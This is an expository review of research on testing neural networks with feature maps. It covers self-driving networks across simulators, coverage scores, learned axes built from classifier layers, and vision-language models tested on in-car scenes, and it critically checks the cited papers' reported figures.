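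After the search, the researchers placed all the roads on a feature map of turn count and curvature, and randomly chose three failing roads to check from each cell that contained failures. They ran each chosen road five times in a third simulator, which the search had not used, and kept it only if the car failed all five times. The roads they kept are simulator-agnostic failures, meaning that the car failed on them in all three simulators.

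MultiSim was compared with digital siblings and with searches in a single simulator. The networks tested were DAVE-2, the vision transformer ViT, and TCP, which also receives the planned route as a series of points. On average, 70 per cent of the failures MultiSim selected were simulator-agnostic, compared with 65 per cent for digital siblings and 47 per cent for single-simulator searches.

The 47 per cent figure is a reason for caution about the maps from *DeepHyperion* and the DeepAtash driving study, which came from BeamNG alone. The figure doesn't apply to them directly, because the networks, roads and search methods differed. But a developer can't tell which dark cells on those maps depend on BeamNG without rerunning the tests outside it.

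The comparison somewhat disadvantages the single-simulator searches, because their failures had to recur in all ten reruns, five in each of two new simulators, while MultiSim's had to recur in only five. A road that makes the car fail 95 per cent of the time in every simulator has a 77 per cent chance of causing a failure in all five reruns and a 60 per cent chance of doing so in all ten.

MultiSim's rate of valid failures also depended heavily on the pair of simulators. With BeamNG and Donkey Car, it was 99 per cent for DAVE-2 and 98 per cent for ViT, but only about 25 per cent for TCP. The best pair for TCP was BeamNG and Udacity, at 80 per cent. The paper's concluding claim of "nearly 100% valid failures" therefore applies to two of the three networks, with one pair of simulators.

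Even the 99 per cent figure may be too high. Udacity was the simulator that checked the failures from BeamNG and Donkey Car, and its car could not steer as sharply as theirs. A car that fails easily on sharp bends will confirm most failures found there.

### Repeatability and the edges of a dark region

The five reruns also address repeatability, because small timing differences between the simulator and the driving software can change a drive even when the road and the network stay the same. Before the main experiments, Sorokin and colleagues had each network drive 16 fairly easy roads ten times in each simulator. The car never left its lane, and its greatest distance from the lane centre varied by less than 0.7 metres.

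The same variation could change the result on a harder road. A drive counts as a failure when the car is more than 2.2 metres from the lane centre, so a car that usually drifts as far as 2.0 metres might pass on one run and fail on the next.

Disagreements between simulators also seem to cluster near the border of failure. The researchers trained a classifier to predict them, and the disagreements it predicted fell between the failing and passing cells on the feature map. A developer can therefore trust the middle of a dark region more than its edges. When MultiSim used this classifier to skip roads on which the simulators would probably disagree, the share of simulator-agnostic failures rose from 26 to 44 per cent for TCP but fell from 99 to 93 per cent for DAVE-2.

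Some disagreements between the simulators followed a pattern. In BeamNG, DAVE-2 sometimes crossed into the left lane when a stretch of road shorter than 15 metres led into a left turn, but it stayed in its lane on the same road in the Donkey Car simulator. The researchers did not trace the cause, which could be the rendering, the physics or the timing.

Requiring a failure every time discards a road where the car leaves its lane in four drives out of five, even though that is a serious problem. It also discards a road where the car fails in two simulators and only just passes in the third. The rule is useful for choosing failures worth an engineer's time, but a developer shouldn't treat the discarded roads as safe.

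Rerunning failures takes much less time than finding them. The searches took about 1,395 hours, and checking more than 6,000 failing tests took a little over 25 hours.

### Cheap simulators can hide failures

Running every test in several detailed simulators multiplies the computation the search needs. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) instead pairs a detailed simulator with a simpler one that gives the driving software the exact positions of other road users. The simpler simulators ran tests 1.8 to 4 times as fast as the detailed ones. The researchers tested Autoware Mini, a complete driving system, in emergency-braking and cut-in scenarios, and FrenetiX, a motion planner, in a highway lane change. Neither steers directly from camera images, so the figures may differ for lane-keeping networks.

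The simple and detailed simulators gave the same verdict in 78.5 per cent of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3 per cent for FrenetiX. Almost all of this agreement was on passes, with both reporting a failure in only 1.7 per cent of scenarios. By the paper's figures, the simple simulators reproduced at most about a quarter of the failures found in the detailed ones. (The breakdown contains an error, because the percentages listed for each system match the other system's agreement rate.) A high overall agreement rate is therefore poor evidence that a failing cell on the map will also fail in another simulator.

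SimFusion uses a classifier to predict whether the two simulators will agree on a scenario, and runs the simpler one only when the predicted probability of agreement is above 0.8. In the same search time, it found an average of 156 confirmed failures per run, compared with 74 for a search that used only the detailed simulator. It also needed 31 per cent fewer detailed simulations.

Much of this gain apparently came simply from mixing the simulators. SimFusion found only 17 per cent more failures than choosing a simulator at random for Autoware Mini, and 22 per cent more for FrenetiX. The paper attributes the gains to learning when the detailed simulator is worth using, but this learning accounts for the smaller part of them.

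When the researchers took a sample of tests that had passed in the simpler simulator and reran them in the detailed one, 20 per cent of the emergency-braking tests and 16 per cent of the FrenetiX tests failed. A pale cell on a feature map filled using the simpler simulator could therefore hide a real weakness, so a developer would need to rerun some of its passing tests too.

### Failures that any system would have

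The MultiSim study calls a failure "valid" if it recurs in every simulator, but the road can still be unrealistic. The sharpest bend on the study's 70-metre example road has a curvature of 0.24, or a radius of about four metres. The guideline that Riccio and Tonella used to judge failing roads sets a minimum radius of about 14 metres at the speed they tested. The car managed the bend in the Udacity simulator, so it can be driven, but a developer would have little reason to retrain a network for it.

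*Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures* (Jodat, Chandar and colleagues, 2023) looked systematically for tests that produce spurious failures. The paper defines a failure as spurious if the test breaks the conditions under which the system is supposed to work. Its two main examples were an aircraft autopilot and a program that manages network traffic, so the evidence doesn't come from vision systems.

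The autopilot has to reach a chosen altitude within 500 seconds. According to one learned rule, it always fails if the pilot points the nose steeply down and keeps the throttle almost closed for the first 300 seconds. But under the aircraft's handbook, pilots should open the throttle and keep the nose from pointing down in order to climb, so this failure is not evidence about the autopilot's quality.

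To find such rules, Jodat and colleagues ran a varied set of tests and trained surrogate models to predict the outcomes of others. They ran one of these other tests only when the prediction was too uncertain to tell whether the test would pass or fail. An algorithm then learned rules of the form "if these conditions hold, the test fails". Across 16 test problems, the rules correctly classified 83 per cent of new tests on average.

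A rule became a candidate for describing spurious failures only if every test that met its conditions had failed. This left 56 rules for the autopilot and seven for the network program. Checks against the handbook confirmed that 47 of the 56 described spurious failures. The other nine could describe spurious failures or point to real faults, and telling which would have required more expertise.

An engineer with more than 25 years of experience approved all seven network rules. One rule set a limit on the combined load of three classes of traffic, and the engineer said they could not have worked it out from experience alone. An inspection of the source code then confirmed that those three classes have priority over the rest.

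A cell on a feature map is a rule of the same kind, such as "the car fails if the curvature is between 0.22 and 0.26 and the road has three turns." Jodat and colleagues' reasoning implies that a cell with a value of exactly 1.00 is the first place to look for invalid tests. But a severe weakness in the network would produce the same value, so the map alone isn't enough to tell whether the tests are invalid.

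For driving, a simple check would be to run the simulator's autopilot on the roads in the cell. The autopilot has access to the exact layout of the road, so if it also leaves the lane, the network is probably not the cause. In the digital siblings study, the autopilot completed every training road in all three simulators, but the paper doesn't report how it did on the roads where the networks failed.

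Invalid tests still have some value because, as Jodat and colleagues point out, a system also needs safeguards against inputs it was never meant to handle, such as an operator's mistake or a faulty sensor reading. But counting failures on such inputs as evidence about the system's main task misleads developers.

### Do a few readable features isolate the failures?

Even when the failures are real, the map's axes may not separate them from the passes. Naziri and colleagues tested this with data from their near-miss method, Foresee, which reruns short parts of a drive with small changes. They described each close encounter with another road user by three easily understood features: the shortest time to collision, the distance and the relative speed. For each of five traffic scenarios, they then used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict which encounters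 would lead to a collision after the changes.

They scored the predictions by recall and precision. Suppose 20 of 200 encounters lead to a collision, and the program flags 60 encounters, including 15 of those 20. Recall is the share of collisions it flagged, 15 of 20, or 0.75. Precision is the share of flagged encounters that led to a collision, 15 of 60, or 0.25.

Recall was between 0.64 and 0.86 in four of the five scenarios and 0.31 in the fifth, in which the car turns right and has to give way to crossing traffic. Precision was only 0.12 to 0.41. The regions picked out by the three features therefore contained most of the failures in four scenarios, but they consisted mainly of passes.

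If the flagged encounters were a region on a feature map, precision would be the region's misbehaviour probability. The best region would have a probability of 0.41, about half the minimum for a dark cell. A two-axis grid would probably do no better, since a random forest can use all three features and place its borders wherever they work best. Similarly, in the SEDE study's results for faces, only five of the 26 described regions had a failure rate above 0.8.

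Part of the problem may be that Foresee produces collisions by randomly swapping the model of a nearby vehicle or changing its steering, and the three features don't record these changes. The same encounter could therefore end in a collision after one change and pass safely after another. Different features might also work better. Some of the conditions Naziri and colleagues found are hard to interpret as warnings, such as a time to collision of more than 1,482 seconds (about 25 minutes).

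### What a coverage score depends on

Blank cells mark the parts of the map that still need testing. Map coverage is the share of cells that contain at least one test. Unlike neuron coverage, it shows which combinations of features are untested, because each axis of the map is a named feature.

Researchers use map coverage to compare and tune test generators. A 2023 competition used it to compare tools that generate self-driving tests, and Sorokin and colleagues used it to choose the MultiSim setting that controls how different a road must be from those already in the archive.

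The score depends heavily on cell size. The table shows the expected coverage from 100 random tests if every cell is equally likely.

| Grid | Cells | Expected coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 25 | 98% |
| 10 × 10 | 100 | 63% |
| 25 × 25 | 625 | 15% |

The tests are equally thorough in all three rows, so a coverage figure means little without the grid size. The range of each axis also matters, because one extreme test can stretch the axis and add a row of nearly empty cells. A comparison between two tools is fair only if both use the same axes, ranges and cell sizes.

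Larger cells raise coverage, but they can hide a cell with a high failure rate. Suppose nine of ten tests fail in one cell and one of ten fails in each of three neighbouring cells. If a developer merges the four cells, the failure rate is 12 in 40, or 0.30, and the map no longer shows the first cell's rate of 0.90. Smaller cells avoid this but contain fewer tests, so fewer of them can meet the confidence rule from *DeepHyperion*.

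A curvature axis also gives gentle bends very few cells. On the MultiSim map, the cell centred on a curvature of 0.04 covers radii from about 17 to 50 metres, while the one centred on 0.24 covers only 3.8 to 4.5 metres. Tests could fill every cell of such a map and still miss most kinds of ordinary bend.

### Impossible, or just untested?

A low coverage score can also mean that many of the cells are impossible to fill. In 2021, DeepHyperion filled an average of about 112 cells on its best driving map, or 18 per cent of a 625-cell grid. If only 150 of those cells can contain a road, the search filled about 75 per cent of the possible cells, but if 500 can, it filled only about 22 per cent.

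Some blank cells are impossible to fill because their features conflict, and others describe cases that occur in reality but that the test generator cannot produce. MultiSim builds each road from five segments, so the road can change direction between segments at most four times. A cell for roads with six turns would stay blank however long the search ran, although real roads often have six turns.

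Producing a test in a cell is the only sure way to show that the cell is possible, as DeepAtash did for three blank digit cells. A failed search doesn't show that a cell is impossible, because the search may have been too short or used the wrong changes. A developer can remove a cell from the total if there is proof that it is impossible, but many blank cells will remain uncertain.

### Measuring an area instead of counting cells

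Neelofar and Aleti (2023), in *Towards Reliable AI*, avoid choosing a cell size by measuring an area instead. They describe each driving test by a set of features and group the features that behave alike. They then try combinations with one feature from each group and keep the combination that best predicts whether a test will fail.

The next step places the tests on a plane called the instance space. Each of a test's two coordinates is a weighted sum of its features. The program chooses the weights by minimising this quantity:

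‖F − BZ‖² + ‖Y − CZ‖², where Z = AF

F contains the features of all the tests, Y their outcomes, and Z their positions on the plane. A contains the weights that turn features into positions. B estimates the features from the positions, and C estimates the outcomes from the positions. The quantity is small when a test's position is enough to recover its features and outcome. On a good plane, each feature therefore rises steadily from one side to the other, with failures at one end and passes at the other.

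Neelofar and Aleti then measure the area that the tests occupy and the area where failures dominate. A near-copy of an existing test lands almost on top of it and adds hardly any area, so a test generator can't raise its score by producing such copies.

An earlier paper on the method, *Identifying and Explaining Safety-critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles via Key Features* (2022), divides the area covered by the tests by the area within a larger, calculated boundary. This boundary estimates where tests could lie, which helps distinguish untested regions from impossible ones, but a point inside it may not correspond to any test that a simulator could run.

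The plane is harder to read than a feature map because each direction mixes several features. A developer has to colour the plane by one feature at a time to see what a region means. The outline of a set of tests can also be misleading, since a few extreme tests may enclose a large area with no tests in the middle.

Neelofar and Aleti report that their measures correlated strongly with the number of failures found, whereas other measures of variety correlated weakly, inconsistently or not at all. Their method has an advantage in this comparison because it uses the test outcomes to select the features and draw the plane, and the area where failures dominate will tend to grow as a test set finds more failures. A similar correlation would be more impressive for a map whose axes were fixed in advance.

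The 2022 paper describes full coverage as impractical because simulation is slow, and recommends testing the regions with many failures more heavily. That saves time, but it repeats the weakness of the early decision-tree searches, which stopped testing regions where no failures had appeared. Researchers still have no agreed standard for how much coverage is enough. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites earlier work that calls meaningful coverage an open challenge. *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) again uses instance spaces to study road features.

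### WM-Cov: counting only valid tests

Some newer simulators use generative models to produce the scene, and the other road users react to the car. These simulators may not produce the kind of test a developer requests. *WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a tester requests a pedestrian crossing the road on a rainy night and gets a daytime scene with only vehicles. The paper therefore distinguishes the conditions a tester requested, those the simulator produced, and those for which it produced at least one valid, non-duplicate test.

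Suppose a developer requests 20 combinations of conditions. The simulator produces 16 of them, but every test it produces for four of those 16 is invalid. Realised coverage is 16/20, or 0.80, which is what an ordinary coverage score would show. Valid coverage is 12/20, or 0.60.

Cui and colleagues requested 360 tests from DriveArena, a generative driving simulator, with the UniAD and VAD networks controlling the car. The simulator completed 304 of the tests and only part of the other 56. Longer drives were more likely to be incomplete. With UniAD, the simulator completed 84 of 90 five-second drives but only 58 of the 90 meant to last 7.5 seconds. A blank cell may therefore also mean that the simulator did not complete a requested test.

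The researchers also examined 1,219 dangerous-looking events from another simulator's logs and judged 690 to be artefacts, such as an emergency stop caused by a break in the simulator's road map. They then compared ways of choosing 100 of the events as evidence. Coverage here combines properties such as the type of interaction, the level of risk and the kind of failure.

| Basis for choosing | Coverage | Valid failures | Artefacts or invalid tests |
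|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.236 | 15 | 55 |
| Coverage only | 0.243 | 17 | 58 |
| Risk only | 0.092 | 100 | 0 |
| WM-Cov | 0.229 | 99 | 0 |

Choosing events by coverage alone was hardly better than choosing them at random, even when measured by coverage, and more than half of the chosen events were artefacts. WM-Cov, which also accounts for risk, realism, duplicates and validity, had only slightly lower coverage and found almost six times as many valid failures.

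Its zero in the last column is partly a result of the selection method, which penalises any event the researchers have already labelled as an artefact. The comparison therefore depends on those labels. In an audit of 141 events, the labels agreed exactly in only 41 per cent of cases. Cohen's kappa was 0.28, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Most disagreements were about which failures were duplicates, while the artefact labels matched completely. Cui and colleagues reviewed the disputed labels themselves, so an outside team might distinguish real failures from artefacts differently.

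## 2024 to 2026: Replacing expert features with learned ones

The expert-written formulas behind the digit and road maps are hard to extend to photographs. Pizza photographs, for example, differ in toppings, lighting and camera angle, and nobody has a short formula for any of these.

Zohdinasab wrote in the 2024 thesis that human-defined features "could not be defined" for ImageNet, a public collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella narrowed this claim to "human-defined, measurable features" in the 2026 journal version of the same work, *Automated Feature Extraction for Testing Deep Learning Systems through Illumination Search*. Neither version describes trying the 2021 labelling procedure on the photographs.

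The narrower wording is more accurate, because people can name features of such photographs. *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) generated tests for ImageNet and three other datasets from plain-language requirements that describe an image's features. But each term in those requirements is either true or false of an image, so a map axis based on one would have two cells instead of a scale.

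DeepTheia, the tool presented in the thesis and the journal article, gets its axes from a neural network instead of from experts.

### From a network's inner layers to two axes

An image classifier turns an image into lists of numbers, one per layer, before it gives an answer. The numbers in the later layers reflect combinations of shapes, colours and textures. DeepTheia can take these numbers from the layer just before the final answer in the classifier under test, or from VGG16, the general-purpose network that SAFE used to describe failing images. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, VGG16's last pooling layer produces 25,088 numbers.

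DeepTheia reduces these numbers to two with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the images differ most. Suppose each image had only two numbers, and the second usually rose by two when the first rose by one. A single axis with weights of about 0.45 and 0.89 would then capture most of the variation. An image that is 2 above average on the first number and 4 above average on the second would have a position of 0.45 × 2 + 0.89 × 4, or about 4.5. With real images, the position on each axis is a weighted sum of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The second axis captures as much of the remaining variation as possible.

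The program calculates the weights from the training images of one class, such as all the pizzas, so a map of pizzas and a map of teddy bears have different axes. The axes also show how pizzas differ from each other, which may have little to do with what makes the classifier fail. Zohdinasab and colleagues say the method keeps most of the information in the original numbers, but they don't report how much two axes kept.

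### New photographs from a diffusion model

DeepTheia fills the map the same way as DeepHyperion and also alters digits by moving control points. For photographs, which have no control points, it uses Stable Diffusion, a model trained to remove noise from images step by step, which can therefore turn noise into a new picture.

Zohdinasab and colleagues first fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the ImageNet training photographs of the chosen class, plus 200 pictures the model had generated. During the search, the model receives a photograph and a prompt such as "A photo of pizza, best quality, extremely detailed". A method called RIVAL keeps the generated image close to the photograph in style and content.

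The prompt is meant to ensure that the new picture still shows a pizza. In one passage of the thesis, Zohdinasab says that such prompts preserve the correct label "with high probability", but the journal version leaves out this qualification. Neither version reports that people checked the labels. If the model generated something closer to a flatbread, a reasonable answer from the classifier would be counted as an error.

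### Cell impurity

A useful map should separate failures from passes. The researchers measure this with cell impurity, the same kind of calculation that they had used to compare maps with heatmaps:

cell impurity = 1 − (share of tests that failed² + share that passed²)

If nine of a cell's ten tests fail, the cell's impurity is 1 − (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.18. Impurity is highest, at 0.5, when five fail, and it is 0 when all ten fail or all ten pass. A map's score is the average impurity of its filled cells.

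The table shows the digit results, averaged over ten one-hour runs. The first three rows come from DeepHyperion-CS with expert axes and the others from DeepTheia.

| Axes | Filled cells (of 625) | Average impurity |
|---|---|---|
| Discontinuity and boldness | 269 | 0.070 |
| Rotation and boldness | 289 | 0.031 |
| Rotation and discontinuity | 279 | 0.083 |
| Learned, from the good classifier | 263 | 0.028 |
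| Learned, from VGG16 | 346 | 0.052 |
| Learned, from a weak classifier | 357 | 0.169 |

The learned axes did about as well as the best expert pair and better than the other two pairs. Zohdinasab and colleagues call the impurity for VGG16 statistically comparable to that for rotation and boldness, but this is hard to reconcile with their figures. The two averages (0.052 and 0.031) are far apart compared with the variation between runs (0.007 and 0.005).

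The weak classifier, which was 88 per cent accurate, filled the most cells but mixed failures and passes much more. The researchers conclude that it had learned poor features, which scattered similar images over many cells. That may be true, but the comparison doesn't show it, because the weak classifier also had many more failures to mix with the passes. On the ordinary test images, its map had 278 filled cells and an average impurity of 0.196, which is possible only if at least 109 cells contained a misread image. The good classifier misreads fewer than 100 images in the whole test set, so the failures on this map must be the weak classifier's own. To test the features alone, the researchers would have had to plot the same classifier's failures on both sets of axes.

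### Pizzas and teddy bears

For ImageNet, the system under test was ResNet50, a standard image classifier. Each search started from 100 training photographs and ran for three hours. The table compares the resulting maps with maps of the existing training photographs. Each entry lists cells first, then average impurity.

| Class and source of axes | Training photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
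| Pizza, ResNet50 | 276 / 0.048 | 146 / 0.021 |
| Pizza, VGG16 | 272 / 0.039 | 185 / 0.011 |
| Teddy bear, ResNet50 | 229 / 0.100 | 164 / 0.061 |
| Teddy bear, VGG16 | 251 / 0.052 | 159 / 0.047 |

VGG16 did at least as well as the classifier's own layers, which is useful for a developer whose classifier is still poor. The search filled fewer cells than the existing photographs did, probably because Stable Diffusion takes 50 steps to generate each image. The paper's summary reports an impurity below 0.04 and more than 200 filled cells, but none of the ImageNet searches filled 200 cells, and both teddy bear maps had an impurity above 0.04.

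About 40 per cent of the filled cells on the ImageNet maps held a single image. A single image either fails or passes, so its cell always has an impurity of 0, however poor the axes are. Without these cells, the average impurity for teddy bears with ResNet50's axes would rise from 0.061 to about 0.10. Zohdinasab and colleagues point out that the share of single-image cells was similar for both sources of axes, so it shouldn't affect the comparison between them. These cells still lower the average impurity of every map, which makes the maps look better than they are.

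Impurity is also low whenever failures are rare. If 2 per cent of the tests failed and the failures were scattered at random, the average impurity would be at most 0.039, below the paper's figure of 0.04, even though the axes separated nothing. Shuffling the outcomes among the images and recalculating the score would have shown how much the axes contributed, but the paper doesn't report this test.

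The shaded digit maps are better evidence. Those with axes from the good classifier or VGG16 had distinct regions of high-risk cells, much like the maps with expert axes.

### What the survey participants could see

Nobody can read a learned axis directly, so the researchers tested whether the images in a cell look alike. They collected 40 completed surveys for digits and 40 for ImageNet through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each survey had ten questions and an attention check. In each question, participants compared four images from one cell with four from different cells at least nine steps apart, and chose which group was "more cohesive".

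| | Images from one cell | Images from distant cells | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 78.25% | 4.00% | 18.50% |
| ImageNet | 78.25% | 8.75% | 13.00% |

(The digit figures add up to 100.75 per cent, so at least one of them is slightly wrong.)

People could therefore usually see that the images in a cell belonged together. The comparison used widely separated cells, which made this easier. Some of the similarity may come from the search, because a cell can fill with altered copies of one photograph, which would look alike whatever axes the map used.

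The survey didn't ask anyone what the images had in common or why the classifier failed on them. Four misclassified pizzas might all be photographed from above, on a white plate, in warm light, with basil, and any or none of these properties could be the reason. To find out, a developer would have to check whether the classifier also fails on other pizzas with each property. In the 2023 study of error groups, people's descriptions were often wrong even when they fitted the images well.

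Zohdinasab's thesis presents this survey as a test of "understandability". The journal version uses the same results but calls the property "cohesiveness", which better describes what the survey measured. Its abstract still describes the groups as "understandable to humans" in over 78 per cent of cases.

### Retraining on the generated failures

For the journal version, the researchers also retrained each classifier on half of the generated failures, together with ordinary images, and tested it on the other half. For digits, accuracy rose from 0 to more than 99 per cent on the held-out failures without falling on ordinary images. The ImageNet experiment, which used only pizzas, was less successful.

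| Source of axes | Held-out generated failures | Ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0 → 51.2% (± 16.8) | 79.2% → 76.7% |
| VGG16 | 0 → 63.3% (± 28.2) | 79.2% → 76.6% |

The gains on the generated pizzas varied so much between runs that a developer couldn't count on either average. The loss on ordinary photographs varied by only 0.02 or 0.03 points. That loss, 2.5 points, is one more error in every 40 photographs, though Zohdinasab and colleagues say there was no significant drop. For most uses, better results on one class in a thousand wouldn't justify the extra errors.

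For comparison, they also retrained ResNet50 on ten pictures from an unmodified Stable Diffusion model, using prompts such as "A photo of pizza". The results of this baseline are unclear. The table gives the accuracy on the generated pictures as 0.58 before retraining and 0.66 afterwards, in a column where the other figures are percentages. If these are percentages too, the classifier got almost every picture wrong, but the text says that such prompts tend to produce "easily classified, prototypical images".

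The figures are probably fractions, which would mean accuracy rose from 58 to 66 per cent. With ten pictures or fewer, accuracy in a single run can change only in steps of at least 10 points, so an average of 0.58 per cent with the reported variation of 0.16 would be impossible.

The researchers tested each version of the classifier on the kind of pictures it had been retrained on, so the two gains aren't comparable and the baseline doesn't show that the map helped. The accuracy on ordinary photographs is more informative. It fell to 76.7 per cent in the baseline too, so the retraining procedure probably caused the loss, not DeepTheia's images.

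### Named features for a car's interior

Researchers at BMW and the Technical University of Munich kept features that people can read instead of switching to learned ones. In *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*, Sorokin and Friedl (2026) tested vision-language models, which take an image and answer questions about it in words. A car could use such a model to notice an unfastened seat belt or a child on board.

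The researchers took the features from the literature on in-car monitoring, then confirmed and refined them with company experts.

| Part of the scene | Features |
|---|---|
| Driver | gender, emotion, height, weight, T-shirt colour, seat belt, phone position |
| Child | child seat present, seat's orientation, child in the seat |
| Light | car lights on or off, three levels of outside light |
| Objects | suitcase (present, position, orientation, colour), phone, cola bottle, can |

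The program starts from the values of these features and draws the scene to match, so no formula is needed to measure them. It places three-dimensional models of the objects in the cabin, adjusts a model of the human body to the chosen height and weight, and fits the seat belt around it. The correct answer to every question about the scene is therefore available from the starting values.

The tool, ISU-Test, uses a genetic algorithm to alter and combine scenes, and repairs impossible results such as a suitcase and a child in the same place. The most promising scenes are those that cause many wrong answers and differ from earlier ones. A model starts with a score of 1 and answers 12 questions. It loses 0.05 for each wrong answer about gender, emotion, the bottle or the can, and 0.10 for any other wrong answer, so a model that misses only the seat belt scores 0.90.

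The table shows the percentage of scenes that counted as failures under a strict and a lenient definition, with ISU-Test first and random scenes second. A score of 0.8 could mean that the model was wrong about both the seat belt and the child.

| Model | At least one wrong answer | Score of 0.8 or less |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.2 / 71.7 | 10.5 / 1.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.0 / 38.2 | 15.2 / 1.5 |
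| MoonDream2 (small, open) | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| BMW prototype | 66.5 / 37.2 | 20.8 / 5.7 |
| BMW prototype, lighter version | 61.7 / 30.0 | 14.2 / 2.3 |

The headline figure, a failure rate up to ten times that for random scenes, comes from Gemini under the lenient definition. Under the strict definition, the search raised Gemini's failure rate by a factor of 1.6. The strict rates look high partly because a scene counts as a failure if the model gets even one of 12 answers wrong. A model that gets each answer right 96 per cent of the time would fail on about 39 per cent of scenes if its errors were independent.

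The random scenes give a better estimate of how often a model fails across these features, because the search deliberately collects failures. In the question-answering tests, the search found hardly any kinds of failure that the random scenes had missed. When Sorokin and Friedl grouped the failing images by appearance, both methods had found failures in every group for the three public models and in at least 95 per cent of the groups for the BMW prototypes.

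Gemini and the BMW prototypes most often got the orientation of the child seat wrong, while GPT-5 most often described a happy driver as serious. The study doesn't show under which conditions these errors occurred. It has no feature map, although every scene comes with the values needed to draw one. For example, a map of outside light against T-shirt colour could show when a model misses the seat belt.

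To test whether the results held outside the renderer, the researchers recreated 53 scenes in a real car with three people and a baby doll. In 89 per cent of comparisons, the lighter BMW prototype was right on both versions or wrong on both. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most answers are right anyway. If a system got 95 per cent of answers right on each version and its errors were unrelated, its results would still match about 90 per cent of the time. The share of rendered failures that recurred in the real car would have been more useful.

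### Changing named features in existing images

Some recent tools combine named features with generative models. *SEFAR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) starts with an expert's tree of features, in which "vehicle in front", for example, is divided into type and colour. An image-editing model changes one feature in an image that the network being tested handles correctly. If the network fails on the edited image, a vision-language model compares the two images and lists the differences, including ones missing from the tree. In one test, the expert had listed black, green and blue as vehicle colours, and the tool added teal.

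That test used a driving network that must not accelerate when a vehicle is close ahead. The network broke this rule in 39.7 per cent of tests when the editing model turned the vehicle green, compared with 11.3 per cent for blue. The editing model may have introduced other changes, so the difference between the colours is stronger evidence than either rate alone.

Another rule was that a car in the leftmost lane must not steer left. The results for two background features form a small feature map of realistic images with readable axes:

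| | Traffic-light pole unchanged | Traffic-light pole changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Lighting unchanged** | 0% (by selection) | 26.7% |
| **Lighting changed** | 29.1% | 51.3% |

Two unrelated weaknesses with these failure rates would cause failures in about 48 per cent of tests, so combining the changes adds little beyond their separate effects, although Mozumder and colleagues conclude that it amplifies the network's weakness. The network failed in about 90 per cent of tests when the editing model could change the whole background, so the named features don't fully describe what makes it fail.

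*Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* changes a learned feature first and interprets it afterwards, rather than the reverse. Its tool, Detect, changes one of an image generator's 9,088 internal settings at a time, then uses a vision-language model to classify the change as relevant or irrelevant to the task.

The researchers tried this on two networks that detect glasses, both more than 99 per cent accurate. Of the settings that strongly affected each network's answer, 65 per cent were relevant to glasses for one network but only 41 per cent for the other. The irrelevant settings included eyebrow height and light strength.

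Detect needs a generator trained on the right kind of image, and one setting can still change several things at once. For dog breeds, the researchers skipped the relevance judgement because it requires expert knowledge that a general vision-language model may lack.

### What a developer can do with each kind of axis

A dark cell is much easier to act on when the map's axes are readable. If a monitoring system misses seat belts on drivers in black T-shirts in low light, a developer can ask a colleague to photograph that situation. An engineer can judge how common it is and whether a brighter cabin light would help. However, someone has to build the scenes or formulas, and the tests miss anything that isn't on the feature list. BMW's features don't include sunglasses or blankets, so the tests can't show whether these cause errors.

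Learned axes need no such list and can place any photograph on the map automatically. A developer with a million unlabelled photographs could pick out those that fall in a dark cell and send only these for labelling. With the BMW features, someone would first have to label the seat belt and the light in every photograph. But a learned cell is defined by a range of numbers, such as "between 3.1 and 3.4 on the first axis", which a photographer, a safety engineer or a driver can't act on.

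If the learned axes come from the classifier under test, retraining it can change what they measure, so maps from before and after a repair may not be comparable. Axes from VGG16 avoid this problem because retraining the classifier doesn't change them.

A learned cell, like a group of errors, can also suggest a new readable axis. If the misread pizzas in a cell all seem to be in warm light, a developer could test whether lighting should be its own axis by using an editing model to change the light without changing the pizza.
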